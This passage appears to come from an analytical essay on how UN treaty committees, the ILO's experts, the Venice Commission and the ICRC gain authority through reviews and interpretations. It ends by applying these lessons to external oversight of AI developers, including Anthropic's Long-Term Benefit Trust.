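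To see whether governments responded, Creamer and Simmons scored the reports that states submitted under the four treaties up to 2014 (2011 for the torture convention). The quality score measures how willing a government is to admit shortcomings and describe specific steps to address them. A report that admitted beatings in police stations and described a new complaints office would score higher than one that only quoted the constitution. The responsiveness score measures how well a report engages with the committee's previous concluding observations, so a state's first report has no responsiveness score. Both scores range from 0 to 1, as a share of the maximum.

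Responsiveness rose over time, although reports under the Covenant lagged behind the rest. Quality also rose, with a partial exception for recent reports on the Covenant and children's rights. These trends show that governments learned what the committees expect in a report. They are weaker evidence that officials adopted the committees' values, because a ministry can write better reports without changing how it treats people. Some of the increase in responsiveness also comes from the simplified procedure, which Germany used for its seventh review and which makes it hard for a government to avoid addressing the committee's concerns. Creamer and Simmons acknowledge that this procedure reinforced the trend in the 2010s.

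The mechanism called learning and capacity building is more practical. A government may agree that it holds too many people before trial but not know what to do about it, and a reviewer's advice can help even if the reviewer has no authority. A member of the Committee against Torture, for example, advised Colombia to use electronic bracelets and community service instead of detention. A member of the women's rights committee told Chile that Argentina had begun to prosecute human traffickers under its money laundering laws.

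Governments can learn from a review only if the right officials attend. Creamer and Simmons found that Latin American governments typically sent more than a dozen officials, including staff from the ministries responsible for carrying out the treaty. The reviews also give governments a reason to collect statistics. In 1990, fewer than 10 per cent of reports to the Human Rights Committee contained figures on relevant outcomes, but the share rose clearly between about 1995 and 2005. Nobody checked whether the figures were accurate, but campaigners can dispute them once they are published.

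There is little direct evidence that governments learn from reporting reviews. In a survey of 26 current and former committee members, 70 per cent agreed that reporting helped them learn about common deficiencies and best practices, but what governments learned may be quite different. Jasper Krommendijk interviewed officials in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland and concluded that they were generally unwilling to learn much from the reviews.

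Domestic mobilisation works through people outside the government. A review gives campaigners, journalists and opposition politicians new information and an expert source to cite, which they can use to put pressure on the government. Under the women's convention, states submitted 182 reports between 2007 and 2014, and the committee received 1,026 shadow reports in reply, about a third of them from groups based in the country concerned. Under the torture convention, the committee typically received more than five shadow reports for each state report, and local groups sent more than international ones in all but two of those years.

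Creamer and Simmons searched the three largest newspapers in each of 15 Latin American countries to see whether the wider public hears about reviews. Coverage of the torture convention rose sharply in the year of a review and was still above its earlier level the following year. The Venezuelan press hardly mentioned the Committee before 2014, but published 25 articles on that year's review.

In Chile, a review's recommendations helped prompt a bill, but it never got out of the lower house. In 2009 the Committee against Torture's top request was that Chile bring its legal definition of torture into line with the convention. Chilean campaigners had raised the same issue with the Committee. Four months later, President Michelle Bachelet presented the bill and cited the recommendations as one reason for it.

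In 2014 ten left-wing deputies introduced another bill, which they described as an effort to comply with the Committee. It became law in 2016, but only after senators removed an article that would have excluded torture from amnesties and time limits on prosecution. The Committee had also wanted this exclusion. Chile took seven years to act on the main recommendation and left out one of the most contested parts.

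The deputies who cited the Committee already favoured reform. Creamer and Simmons argue that its recommendations gave supporters something to rally around, and don't claim that it caused the law. Mobilisation can therefore work even if the government doesn't respect the committee, as long as legislators or voters do, or politicians expect them to. Companies have no parliament or electorate of their own, so a panel for AI developers would need some other audience to fill this role.

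The last mechanism is law development, in which courts use the committees' output in judgments that do bind governments. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against states in the Americas, went furthest in a case about the deaths of 107 suspected gang members in a Honduran prison. Three committees had recommended that Honduras change or repeal its law on unlawful association, and the Court ordered it to do so as part of the reparations, which made the advice a legal obligation. But Creamer and Simmons point out that a court citing a committee doesn't prove that the state complies with the judgment.

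All four mechanisms could operate at once, and a count of shadow reports or court citations can't show how much each contributes. If mobilisation accounts for most of the effect, for example, a committee could achieve a great deal without persuading any official in the delegation.

### Review as a repeated exchange

Creamer and Simmons give three reasons why the effect should build up. Each review restates the state's commitments in public, which makes it harder to go back on them. Recommendations become more detailed with each round. A committee that already knows a country's difficulties can also give feedback that leads to more responsive reports and eventually to better policies.

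They compare this process with the approach Gráinne de Búrca, Robert Keohane and Charles Sabel described in *Global Experimentalist Governance* (2014). Participants start from a broad shared goal and look for ways to reach it, because nobody knows the best one in advance. If the goal is to reduce torture in detention, a government can try a new form of police training and report the results. Local groups can report what still happens in the cells, and the committee can compare both accounts with experience elsewhere. The next review starts from what all three have learned.

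This helps explain why one review might achieve little, and it means the exchange depends on people who can safely contradict the government. Local groups submit more shadow reports where torture is worse, but where a government tortures systematically, they are much more reluctant to submit them than international organisations are. Creamer and Simmons accept that in stable autocracies the risk of repression tends to outweigh the benefits of mobilisation. They looked for mobilisation in Latin America partly because it had relatively democratic institutions and an active civil society, so their evidence for this mechanism may not apply elsewhere.

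Experimentalist governance can also involve changing the shared goals or rules in light of experience. Creamer and Simmons say their account doesn't necessarily require this. A human rights committee can work with the same treaty for decades because what counts as a beating changes slowly. A panel for AI developers would probably have to revise its standards much more often.

### How reviews fail

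Reviews can't build on one another until a state submits its first report. At the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 states in the torture convention had still not done so, including Somalia, whose report was 26 years late. Another 37 had at least one later report overdue, for a total of 62 states, or 38 per cent. That total somewhat overstates the failure because it includes states whose deadlines the Committee had officially moved to manage its workload. The record on first reports was much better under the women's convention, where only five of 188 members were missing one in 2016.

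Creamer and Simmons found that states in more treaties are more likely to report, and that reporting once doesn't make a state less likely to report again. This contradicts critics who often blame missing reports on fatigue from having to report under several treaties. Creamer and Simmons think the main problem is a lack of money and skilled staff. The Committee against Torture has also begun to review some states that have never reported, so a government can no longer be sure of avoiding scrutiny by not reporting.

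Some governments report regularly but reveal little. Democracies generally admit problems and respond to the committee's concerns, while autocracies often whitewash their records. Governments' answers during the dialogue can be just as uninformative. In 2016 Olivier de Frouville, a member of the Human Rights Committee, complained to the Colombian delegation about the "vagueness and evasiveness" of its replies.

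Companies have produced boilerplate too. A section of the US Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required firms to disclose each year whether their products contained certain minerals from Congolese mines that armed groups controlled. In the early reports, companies typically claimed that they couldn't determine who controlled the mines. Some later began to trace their suppliers, and outside auditors learned to certify sources as conflict-free. Unlike governments in Geneva, however, these companies were reporting under a national law.

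The committees also contribute to the failures. Their unpaid members sometimes take more than a year to respond to a report, by which time some of it is out of date. The Committee on the Rights of the Child stopped following up on its recommendations because it lacked resources. Some governments complain of a "one-way dialogue" that feels like appearing in court. Creamer and Simmons also advise the committees not to grade states' performance, because officials may concentrate on avoiding a low mark and stop listening to the arguments. The Human Rights Committee's letter grades for follow-up replies carry this risk.

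Funding shortages make reviews harder to carry out. In 2019, budget cuts by the UN General Assembly raised the possibility of cancelled meetings, and in 2025 the Human Rights Committee lost its autumn session because of the UN's financial crisis.

Delays matter more if reviews work through repetition. Creamer and Simmons warned in 2020 against a plan to review each state only every seven or eight years, because campaigners, journalists and officials would lose sight of the recommendations between reviews. Over 24 years, a state would go through six reviews at four-year intervals but three at the eight-year interval Germany now faces. If each review had the same effect as in the torture study, the longer interval would halve the gain.

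## How much weight do a committee's interpretations carry?

A committee that reviews each state only once every eight years can publish general comments between reviews to tell every state what it thinks the treaty requires. Governments can quietly ignore a recommendation, but several have formally objected to general comments, because courts, campaigners and later committees can use them against any state that joined the treaty.

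### From reporting guidance to statements of law

Article 40 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to submit reports and allows the Human Rights Committee to send them whatever "general comments" it considers appropriate. During the Cold War, Committee members from the Eastern bloc opposed published criticism of individual states, so the Committee used this power to address all the states at once. The first comments, from 1981, were short, and some only covered what governments should put in their reports. Later ones are much longer and explain what a right means and what it requires states to do.

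Other committees issue them too, and some call them "general recommendations". By 2020 the committees had adopted 172, after a steady rise since the 1970s. The Committee against Torture adopted very few of these.

Committees have no fixed procedure for drafting general comments. A committee usually appoints one member as rapporteur, who has considerable freedom in writing the draft. The committee then normally shares the draft with governments and campaign groups, considers their replies, reviews the text a final time and adopts it. Governments can comment but have no vote. In law they don't need one, because a general comment only gives the committee's reading of duties that states accepted when they joined the treaty. Critics doubt that general comments only interpret existing duties.

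### Who helps to write them

Rapporteurs do much of this work unpaid, often alongside another job, and the secretariat has few staff to spare, so they need help with research and technical questions, and sometimes money for meetings. Campaign groups, academics and officials of other agencies offer more help than a rapporteur can use, and the contributions most likely to reach the text come from people the rapporteur already knows and trusts.

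The Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights includes rights to food and health but not to water. Campaigners had wanted to fill that gap for decades before the comment on the right to water. Governments were reluctant, partly because many had handed their water supply to private companies and feared having to answer for those companies' failures.

The director of an NGO suggested a general comment to a committee member he had worked with before, a professor of international law. The professor volunteered as rapporteur. The NGO also wrote to the committee's chair, urging it to finish before the UN's International Year of Freshwater in 2003. Nobody on the committee was a technical expert on water, so the drafters brought in a water and land specialist from a development organisation, who had never worked on human rights, and an official from the World Health Organization. They met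 informally in the NGO's offices to work on the text. The committee discussed the final draft in public only once, without publishing it beforehand, and adopted it in November 2002 after about a year's work.

The committee left out a right to sanitation, which the campaigners had wanted, largely because members thought international law did not yet support one. But it still recognised a right that the Covenant doesn't mention. Governments soon accused it of exceeding its mandate, including some that had never ratified the Covenant.

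The Committee against Torture took much longer to write a comment it needed just as badly. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Israel and the United States were arguing that the torture convention allowed their interrogation of terrorism suspects. In November 2000 the Association for the Prevention of Torture, an NGO, proposed a comment on the definition of torture, but the committee didn't take it up. After the attacks of September 2001, the committee sent only a letter reminding all the states that the prohibition of torture applies in all circumstances.

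Another proposal failed in 2002, when committee member Felice Gaer warned that NGOs feared a revised definition would weaken the existing one. In 2003 a colleague wrote a draft and sent it to NGOs before consulting the rest of the committee, which criticised both the procedure and the content. Gaer then worked on a new draft with outside experts on law and gender, and presented it in 2006. In the final comment, adopted in November 2007, the committee states that the ban on cruel treatment short of torture is as absolute as the ban on torture itself, even when a state is fighting terrorism or acting outside its own territory. The United States replied that the committee had overstepped its mandate and that the comment read like an advisory opinion from an international court.

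Both comments had unusually large effects, so they may not be typical of how outsiders shape such texts. The failed drafts on torture suggest that outside contacts aren't enough. The 2003 draft also went to NGOs, and it failed because neither they nor the other members liked it.

### What one comment led to

In 2018 the Human Rights Committee adopted General Comment 36, on the right to life, which names climate change as one of the most serious threats to that right. Eight people from four small islands in Australia's Torres Strait, and six of their children, complained to the Committee that Australia had failed to upgrade their sea walls and reduce its emissions. In 2022 the Committee found that Australia had violated their rights, and its decision often cites General Comment 36.

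However, the islanders did not win on the right to life, because most Committee members thought Australia still had time to protect the islands before they became uninhabitable. The Committee did find violations of the rights to family life and to enjoy one's culture. The comment had helped to establish that damage from climate change could be a human rights matter, but it didn't decide the outcome, even though the Committee that wrote it also heard the case.

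Committees often cite their own earlier work. Kanetake's *Giving Due Consideration*, a study of how national courts treat the committees' findings, gives an example from 2016. The committee on women's rights told the Netherlands to carry out an earlier decision on a complaint, citing one of its own general recommendations in support. Such references make a committee's position more consistent, but they don't show that anyone else accepts it. Acceptance by national courts is a harder test, because courts have no duty to follow a committee.

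### What courts do with them

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, gave the committees their best-known endorsement in 2010. Guinea had sued the Democratic Republic of the Congo for detaining and expelling Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman, and the Court had to interpret the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It said it was "in no way obliged" to follow the Human Rights Committee but should give "great weight" to the Committee's interpretation. The Court reasoned that states had set up this independent body specifically to supervise the treaty, and that people and governments both need the law to be clear and consistent.

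The Court reached the opposite result in *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* in 2021. The Emirates had ordered Qataris to leave the country, and Qatar argued that this was racial discrimination. The committee that monitors the convention against racial discrimination had said in a general recommendation that treating people differently because of their citizenship can violate the convention. The Court considered this position, applied the usual rules of treaty interpretation, concluded that "national origin" in the convention does not include a person's current nationality, and dismissed the case. Kanetake also describes the Court as rather dismissive of the Committee against Torture's interpretation in a 2012 case between Belgium and Senegal.

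In the Diallo case, the committee's view supported a reading the Court had reached on its own. In the Qatar case, the committee's view conflicted with the Court's reading, and the Court did not follow it. Neither judgment shows that "great weight" changed the result, although the committees' views may have influenced the judges in ways their written reasons don't reveal.

National courts are more guarded. Kanetake collected 150 decisions from 41 jurisdictions, dating from 1982 to 2016, and later added 40 from 21 jurisdictions. In these decisions, courts did not treat a committee's findings as a sufficient basis for a final decision. When a prisoner asked the Irish Supreme Court in 2002 to act on the Human Rights Committee's finding that Ireland had breached his right to equality before the law, the court replied that nothing in the treaty made the Committee's views binding. In 2016, the Philippine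 Supreme Court refused to order the government to compensate a man whose mistreatment in detention the Committee had condemned. It cited one of the Committee's own general comments, arguing that decisions with only "important characteristics" of a judicial decision must be mere recommendations.

Both of those cases concerned decisions on individual complaints, which one might expect to carry more weight in court than general comments because they deal with particular facts. Judges sometimes accept a weaker duty to consider what a committee has said before making up their own minds. The legal basis for this duty is disputed. But a judge who accepts it has to engage with the committee's reasoning, and Kanetake thinks courts and committees can learn from each other this way.

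Her collection can't show how often judges ignore the committees, because it consists of decisions that mention them. A 2004 study by the International Law Association found no identifiable references to the committees by courts in a long list of countries, including Argentina, Egypt and Malaysia. Many judges may never have seen the committees' documents, which are often unavailable in their language. Governments can still act on a committee's findings when courts don't. By 2017, the Committee against Torture had counted satisfactory or partly satisfactory outcomes in 55 of the 131 complaints in which it had found a violation.

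### The dispute over the right to strike

An argument over one interpretation stopped part of the review system at the International Labour Organization (ILO) from working. The ILO is a UN agency in which governments, employers and trade unions make decisions together. Its Committee of Experts, founded in 1926, has 20 independent members who examine each state's reports on the labour conventions it has joined. A second committee, of government, employer and worker delegates, then chooses some of the cases the experts have raised and discusses them at the annual conference.

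The ILO's Convention No. 87, adopted in 1948, protects the freedom to form and join trade unions. It doesn't mention strikes, and the experts gradually arrived at a right to strike. In 1959 they said that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention. By 1973 they regarded a general ban as a considerable restriction on what unions could do for their members. In 1992 they concluded that unions' right to organise their activities includes going on strike.

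Employers' delegates began to challenge this reading in 1989. At the 2012 conference they refused to discuss any case that involved the right to strike, the two sides couldn't agree on a list of cases, and the conference committee examined none that year. Since then, the committee has avoided mentioning the right to strike in its conclusions on individual countries. According to Novitz's *The Restricted Freedom to Strike*, by 2014 employers were also complaining about how minutely detailed the experts' rules on strikes had become.

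In 2013 the employers argued that interpretation was not part of the experts' job. The experts' terms of reference didn't mention it, and the ILO's constitution gives the ICJ the power to settle what a convention means. The employers wanted the experts' reports to carry a notice that the views in them were neither binding nor legally authoritative.

The ILO's Governing Body referred the matter to the Court in November 2023, by 33 votes to 21 with two abstentions, according to CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank. The workers' side had proposed asking whether the convention protects the right to strike and whether the experts were competent to say so, but the Governing Body removed the second question before the vote. In *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue*, the International Organisation of Employers insisted that employers acknowledged a right to strike but wanted governments,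 employers and workers to negotiate its limits.

In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, its advisory opinion of 21 May 2026, the International Court of Justice agreed with the workers, by ten votes to four, that the convention protects the right to strike. The Court first found that the word "activities" in the convention's text was broad enough to include strikes. It then considered whether the states' reactions to the experts and the ILO's other supervisory bodies amounted to an agreement about what the convention means. It found no such agreement because some states had opposed the supervisors' reading, though a significant majority had accepted it. Two UN human rights covenants also supported reading the convention to include strikes.

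The Court considered the supervisors' statements in their own right only after reaching this conclusion. It acknowledged that the ILO bodies differ from the human rights committees, but they do similar work. It held that it could give their statements "great weight" as a supplementary means of interpretation, which a court can use to confirm a reading it has already reached. As in the Diallo case, the Court cited the supervisors to support an answer it could have given without them.

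Even this limited endorsement divided the judges. The legal scholar Julia Emtseva summarises their separate opinions in *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Judge Bhandari agreed with the result but preferred to give the experts' interpretation "due weight", assessed case by case, because the ILO's supervisors work within a system of negotiation and have less judicial authority than the human rights committees. Judge Tomka, who dissented, said the experts' position couldn't serve as authoritative guidance because states had repeatedly contested it. He also thought the Court had implicitly answered the question about the experts' competence, which the Governing Body had deliberately left out.

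The opinion isn't binding, and the Court expressly declined to say how far the right to strike extends. Employers can therefore keep arguing about notice periods, essential services and who has the power to decide on them. The ILO's Governing Body is due to discuss the opinion in November 2026 (Mishra, 2026, *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*). Emtseva doubts that workers and employers will treat it as a helpful clarification. The experts' reading survived the dispute, but for fourteen years the delegates who were supposed to follow up their findings avoided the subject.

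### Has the committee made law without permission?

States joined a particular text, and most treaties require their consent to amend it. A general comment can have much of the effect of an amendment without that consent. A small committee adopts it, sometimes with a handful of acquaintances doing much of the drafting, and no state can vote it down or appeal. The committee then applies the comment in its reviews, and courts and other committees cite it. After twenty years, a state that objected from the start has to explain why it departs from established practice. The comment may well be a good idea, as a right to water probably is. But the states gave the committee the job of monitoring an agreement, and people who think a committee can extend an agreement whenever it has good reasons may hesitate to join the next one.

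The employers could have made this objection even if they agreed with everything the experts wrote about strikes, because it concerns whether the experts were entitled to write it. Governments have made similar complaints about other comments, including the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 24, which covers the conditions states attach when they join a treaty.

Supporters of the committees reply that nobody can monitor compliance with a text without deciding what it means. The workers' group at the ILO makes this point, according to the NGO Third World Network. A committee that asks whether a country's strike ban is compatible with freedom of association needs a view on whether that freedom includes strikes. Publishing that view at least treats all governments alike and lets them contest it openly.

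States have also endorsed some comments after they were issued. The UN General Assembly acknowledged the comment on torture in a 2008 resolution and recognised a right to water and sanitation in 2010, although 41 states abstained from the vote on water. These resolutions make it harder to claim that the committees were imposing their own ideas on unwilling states. They don't prove that the comments changed anyone's mind, since campaigners had been pressing governments on both subjects for years.

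I find the reply convincing for interpretations that a committee needs in order to review a particular state, and less so for the rest.

 

The ILO's experts could hardly examine a ban on strikes without deciding whether the convention covers strikes. They had less need to develop detailed rules for situations that no report had raised. The way a committee drafts its interpretations also affects their weight. The water committee would have been easier to defend if it had published its final draft and answered the governments' objections before adopting it, which would have required little except time.

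An AI developer could raise the same objection if a panel published its own view of what counts as an adequate safeguard. The developer would have agreed to be reviewed against a certain text, and the panel would be interpreting that text as requiring more than the developer had thought. But the panel would have to interpret the text somehow, because safety frameworks use many words such as "adequate" and "significant".

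### Can a body live on opinions alone?

The Venice Commission is the closest example of a body that does little but publish interpretations, so it helps show whether that is enough to create authority. The Council of Europe set up this group of independent legal experts in 1990 to advise on constitutions, elections and courts. It has no treaty of its own to oversee and doesn't regularly review its member states. It mainly issues non-binding opinions, usually on a law or draft law that someone has asked it to examine. Even so, governments regularly ask for its advice, and the European Court of Human Rights cites its work.

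The Commission's experience suggests that a body can build authority through its opinions, but under conditions that general comments rarely meet. Most of the Commission's opinions answer a request, often from the government whose law is in question, and a government that has asked for advice can't easily say that the Commission had no right to give it. Each opinion also deals with a specific text, so lawyers elsewhere can judge its quality and decide whether to rely on the Commission's work next time. A general comment normally comes without a request from the states and applies to all of them.

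The Commission also draws influence from member states, which appoint its experts, and from the European Union, which refers to its opinions when assessing countries that want to join. Some compliance with its opinions therefore comes from something closer to coercion than to authority. Where that pressure is weak, a government that requests an opinion may still not follow it. Poland's government asked the Commission in December 2015 for an opinion on changes to the country's Constitutional Tribunal. In March 2016 the Commission criticised the changes and warned the government against refusing to publish a judgment in which the Tribunal had struck them down, but the government still refused to publish it.

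General comments mostly rely on authority that a committee already has. The ICJ gave weight to the Human Rights Committee's interpretation because states had appointed the Committee to supervise the Covenant. It would have treated the same interpretation from a university department as one more legal argument. Issuing general comments can weaken a committee's authority, but the committee can recover it if states or courts later adopt its reading. The General Assembly adopted a committee's reading on water after eight years, while at the ILO more than three decades passed between the employers' first challenge and the Court's opinion. A new panel with no appointment or record would have little authority to rely on during such a wait, so it would do better to begin as the Venice Commission did, by answering specific questions, in this case from developers or governments.

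## Does being the appointed keeper of the text give a body authority?

In 2010, the International Court of Justice gave weight to the UN Human Rights Committee's reading of the Covenant, partly because states had set up the Committee to supervise that treaty. The Committee had already made a bolder version of this argument on its own behalf in *General Comment No. 33 on Obligations of States Parties* (2009). The comment covers the Optional Protocol, a separate treaty under which a state allows individuals to complain to the Committee, which calls its decisions on these complaints "Views".

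### The Committee's case for itself

The Committee describes its Views as "an authoritative determination by the organ established under the Covenant itself", though it admits that it isn't a court. It traces the Views' importance to its role under both treaties, and adds that its members are impartial and decide "in a judicial spirit". States must keep their treaties in good faith, and the Committee takes this to include a duty to cooperate with it. It concludes that a state must use whatever means it has to give effect to the Views.

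Consent is clearer here than in most of the Committee's work. Individuals can bring complaints only against a state that has joined the Optional Protocol as well as the Covenant, so every government that receives Views has accepted the Committee under both treaties.

It is less clear what the government accepted. Under article 1 of the Protocol, a state recognises the Committee's competence "to receive and consider" complaints. In a standard paragraph of its Views, the Committee says the state has recognised its competence "to determine" whether there was a violation. Nobody can consider a complaint properly without forming an opinion on it, so the change of wording is natural. But a company that hires an auditor also agrees to let the auditor form an opinion of its accounts. The company has to open its books, and it would be acting in bad faith if it didn't read the report, but it hasn't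 agreed in advance that the auditor will be right.

Appointment therefore entitles the Committee to a hearing and a reasoned reply, and perhaps to some benefit of the doubt. To grant it more authority, a government would have to accept General Comment 33, which is itself one of the Committee's non-binding interpretations and so is unlikely to convince a government that doubts the others.

The Committee's account of its experience also suggests that appointment isn't enough. Some states rejected the Views without ever having answered the complaint, and others rejected them even after taking part and having their arguments fully considered. In 1997 the Committee decided to appoint one of its members to write to such governments and meet their diplomats, and it reports that in a number of cases this led states to accept Views they had ignored. The Committee's legal standing was the same before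 and after those meetings, so persistence probably made the difference, though its standing may still be why the diplomats agreed to meet.

### The dispute over reservations

The UN Human Rights Committee took the custodial argument furthest in 1994, when it claimed the power to decide which reservations are valid. A reservation is a condition that a state attaches when it joins a treaty, usually to exclude or limit a duty. According to *CCPR General Comment No. 24* (1994), 46 of the 127 states that had joined the Covenant by that November had entered 150 reservations between them.

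Under the general law of treaties, a state may not enter a reservation that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and other states can object if they think one is. The Committee thought this system worked badly for human rights. A government loses little when another keeps the right to mistreat its own citizens, so it may not bother to object, and its silence doesn't mean approval. The Committee concluded that it "necessarily falls to the Committee" to decide whether a reservation is compatible. It also said that an invalid reservation would generally fall away, leaving the state bound by the duty it had tried to exclude.

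In its *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)* (1995), the United States replied that the Covenant's drafters could have let the Committee issue binding interpretations but "deliberately chose not to do so". It also insisted that its reservations were part of its consent, so its whole ratification might be void if they were ineffective. The United States had a stake in the question, because it had reserved the right to execute people for crimes they committed as minors.

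The United Kingdom's reply, *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)* (1995), was friendlier and probably more damaging. The government said that general comments "command great respect" although they aren't binding. It accepted that the Committee must sometimes form a view on a reservation, for instance to question a state about its report, but it objected to the word "determine". It argued that the parties could give the Committee a new power only by amending the Covenant, and that a decision could settle a reservation's status only if every party had agreed beforehand to accept the decision. The government also warned that states might refuse to ratify human rights treaties, or leave them, if they couldn't assure their parliaments that their reservations would hold.

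France also objected, and answered the custodial argument by saying that a committee created by a treaty has only the powers that the treaty's parties gave it.

The British warning came true at least once. In 1998 Trinidad and Tobago left the Optional Protocol and rejoined with a reservation that barred complaints from prisoners on death row. The next year the Committee defended the text by holding the reservation invalid, and it agreed to consider a complaint from one of those prisoners, Rawle Kennedy. In 2000 Trinidad and Tobago left the Protocol altogether, and people there lost the right to complain to the Committee about anything.

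The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, said in its 2011 guide on reservations that committees may assess reservations when their work requires it, but that an assessment has no more legal force than the document containing it. Under the guide, a state with an invalid reservation normally remains bound by the treaty without it, unless the state has shown that it would not have joined without the reservation. The guide is close to the British position on the Committee's powers, but closer to the Committee's position on what happens to the reservation.

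A founding text therefore limits its keeper's authority as well as supporting it. In *The influence of politics*, a practitioners' account of the treaty committees, Zyberi and Salama report that some states contest the committees' follow-up procedures, urgent actions and requests for interim measures because they see no basis for them in the treaties. According to the Committee's own evidence, follow-up helped get governments to accept its Views.

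### Who chooses the keepers?

The custodial argument would be weaker if committee members acted for their governments rather than independently. In *Electing the Experts*, Carraro (2019) used a survey and 40 interviews to examine how states choose committee members and whether those members are expert and independent. She found that the elections are highly political but that the committees as a whole have a "surprisingly high" level of independent expertise.

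*When states elect the experts*, Maastricht University's summary of the research, reports that the rules on nomination are vague enough to leave governments a lot of freedom. The United Kingdom advertises the position in major newspapers, while other countries choose less openly and sometimes nominate people close to the government. States then bargain over votes. Expertise is not the main criterion, as Zyberi and Salama note in discussing Carraro's work, but a state gains prestige when it nominates a respected expert.

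Carraro attributes the good result mainly to committees deciding by consensus, which lets colleagues filter out a biased recommendation before it reaches the final text. For example, while the Human Rights Committee was adopting its general comment on the right to life in October 2018, its chair, the former Egyptian ambassador Ahmed Fathalla, made anti-abortion statements that contradicted parts of the comment. His views stayed out of the text, but he expressed them in public, and the political scientist Nina Reiners warned that members who cast doubt on their own committee's decisions put its credibility at risk. Carraro also found that people regard academics as more objective than members with closer ties to a government.

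These findings, like Carraro's others, rest on insiders' opinions. Under a consensus rule, one member can also get a well-founded criticism removed because they find it awkward, and outsiders wouldn't see that happen.

Election by the reviewed states helps a committee because no government can say that strangers imposed the members on it. But a state can also weaken the committee by nominating someone who will go easy on it. The Human Rights Committee partly limits this risk by allowing only one member of each nationality, so a government's favourite has to persuade 17 colleagues whom more than 170 other states helped to choose. If a single AI developer appoints its own reviewers, no other voters dilute its influence. Candidates for the treaty committees have also begun to answer questions at informal public hearings, which required no treaty changes.

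### A guardian without a reporting procedure

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) shows that recognition can give a body authority without elections or reports. It is a private association, founded in Geneva in 1863, whose governing members are Swiss citizens and choose their own successors. But states wrote the ICRC into the Geneva Conventions of 1949, the main treaties on the treatment of people in war. Governments also helped adopt the statutes of the Red Cross movement, which make the ICRC responsible for working towards the faithful application of this law.

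States do not have to send the ICRC periodic reports. Its delegates visit prisons and camps, talk to detainees in private and give their findings to the authorities in confidence. The ICRC usually goes public only when repeated private efforts have failed. In an international war, the Geneva Conventions entitle it to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians. In a civil war it can only offer its services, but governments and armed groups often accept. Its standing also protects its confidentiality. In 1999 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that a former ICRC interpreter could not testify about what he had learned in his work.

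Few review bodies get this kind of access, but it still depends on the cooperation of whoever is holding the prisoners. In 2022 the ICRC complained publicly that it could not reach all the prisoners of war in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, although the treaty gives it that right. Israel stopped ICRC visits to Palestinian detainees after the attacks of October 2023. States also dispute the ICRC's interpretations, much as they dispute general comments. After the ICRC published a large study of customary humanitarian law in 2005, the US government criticised the study's method at length.

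Switzerland and the ICRC tried to add something like a reporting review. After an international conference called for work on compliance in 2011, they consulted governments for four years and then proposed a regular, voluntary meeting where states would discuss the law and their own reports on how they were applying it. The meeting would not have singled out individual countries for criticism, but opponents feared it would become politicised. States failed to agree on the proposal at the next conference, in December 2015, and promised only to keep talking. Those talks ended in 2019 without an agreement.

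The states' refusal shows that more than a century of recognition as guardian gave the ICRC no power to introduce even a mild form of reporting later. They weren't rejecting the ICRC itself, since states would have run these meetings. Some governments may accept the ICRC because it keeps what it sees confidential. Confidentiality gets its delegates into prisons, but it also means the public can't judge whether a government listens to them.

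### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Some AI developers have appointed custodians of their founding texts. Anthropic's text is a short statement of public purpose. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, the company must include this statement in its certificate of incorporation, and its directors must balance the purpose against stockholders' financial interests. The purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to have five members with no financial stake in the company, has the same purpose.

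When Anthropic announced the Trust, it said that its own board had chosen the first five trustees after a year-long search and that trustees would elect their successors for one-year terms. In announcing a later appointment, it said that the trustees select new members "in consultation with Anthropic". *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that there were four trustees in October 2026: the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and Stubbs. Only Shah was one of the original five. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had left the Trust in August to become an Anthropic executive. Whatever his reasons, a trustee who might want such a job has a motive not to antagonise the company.

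The Trust's main power is to elect and remove directors, which it does through a special class of shares with no economic value. At first these shares let it elect one of five directors, rising in stages to three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The board later grew to seven. When the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority.

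The Trust can lose that majority by leaving a seat empty. On 7 October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed three directors elected by the Trust, three elected by stockholders and one vacancy among the Trust's four seats. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks any tie. The Trust could presumably restore its majority by filling the seat, but until then the directors it elected could not outvote the others.

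Even with a full board, the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to work through directors, who must exercise their own judgement. The Trust also has a right to advance notice of certain major changes to the company.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public adds a second centre of control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out a structure that gives the company's seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the vote on general stockholder matters. Those matters include the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a revised prospectus kept the same division.

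The Trust's standing also depends on the people it is supposed to check. The original design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026) read the registration statement and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Outsiders have had trouble checking the exact terms because, as loops noted, the company's certificate of incorporation was public in early October but the trust agreement was not.

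The Trust has visibly used its power to appoint directors, but it doesn't seem to have removed one or opposed management in public. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), an annual account of the company's progress towards its purpose, ends with a commentary of about two pages from the Trust. This is a small step towards a reporting review, since the custodian is commenting publicly on the company's own account. But directors may listen to the Trust because they know it can replace them, so their cooperation is poor evidence of authority.

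### The OpenAI Foundation

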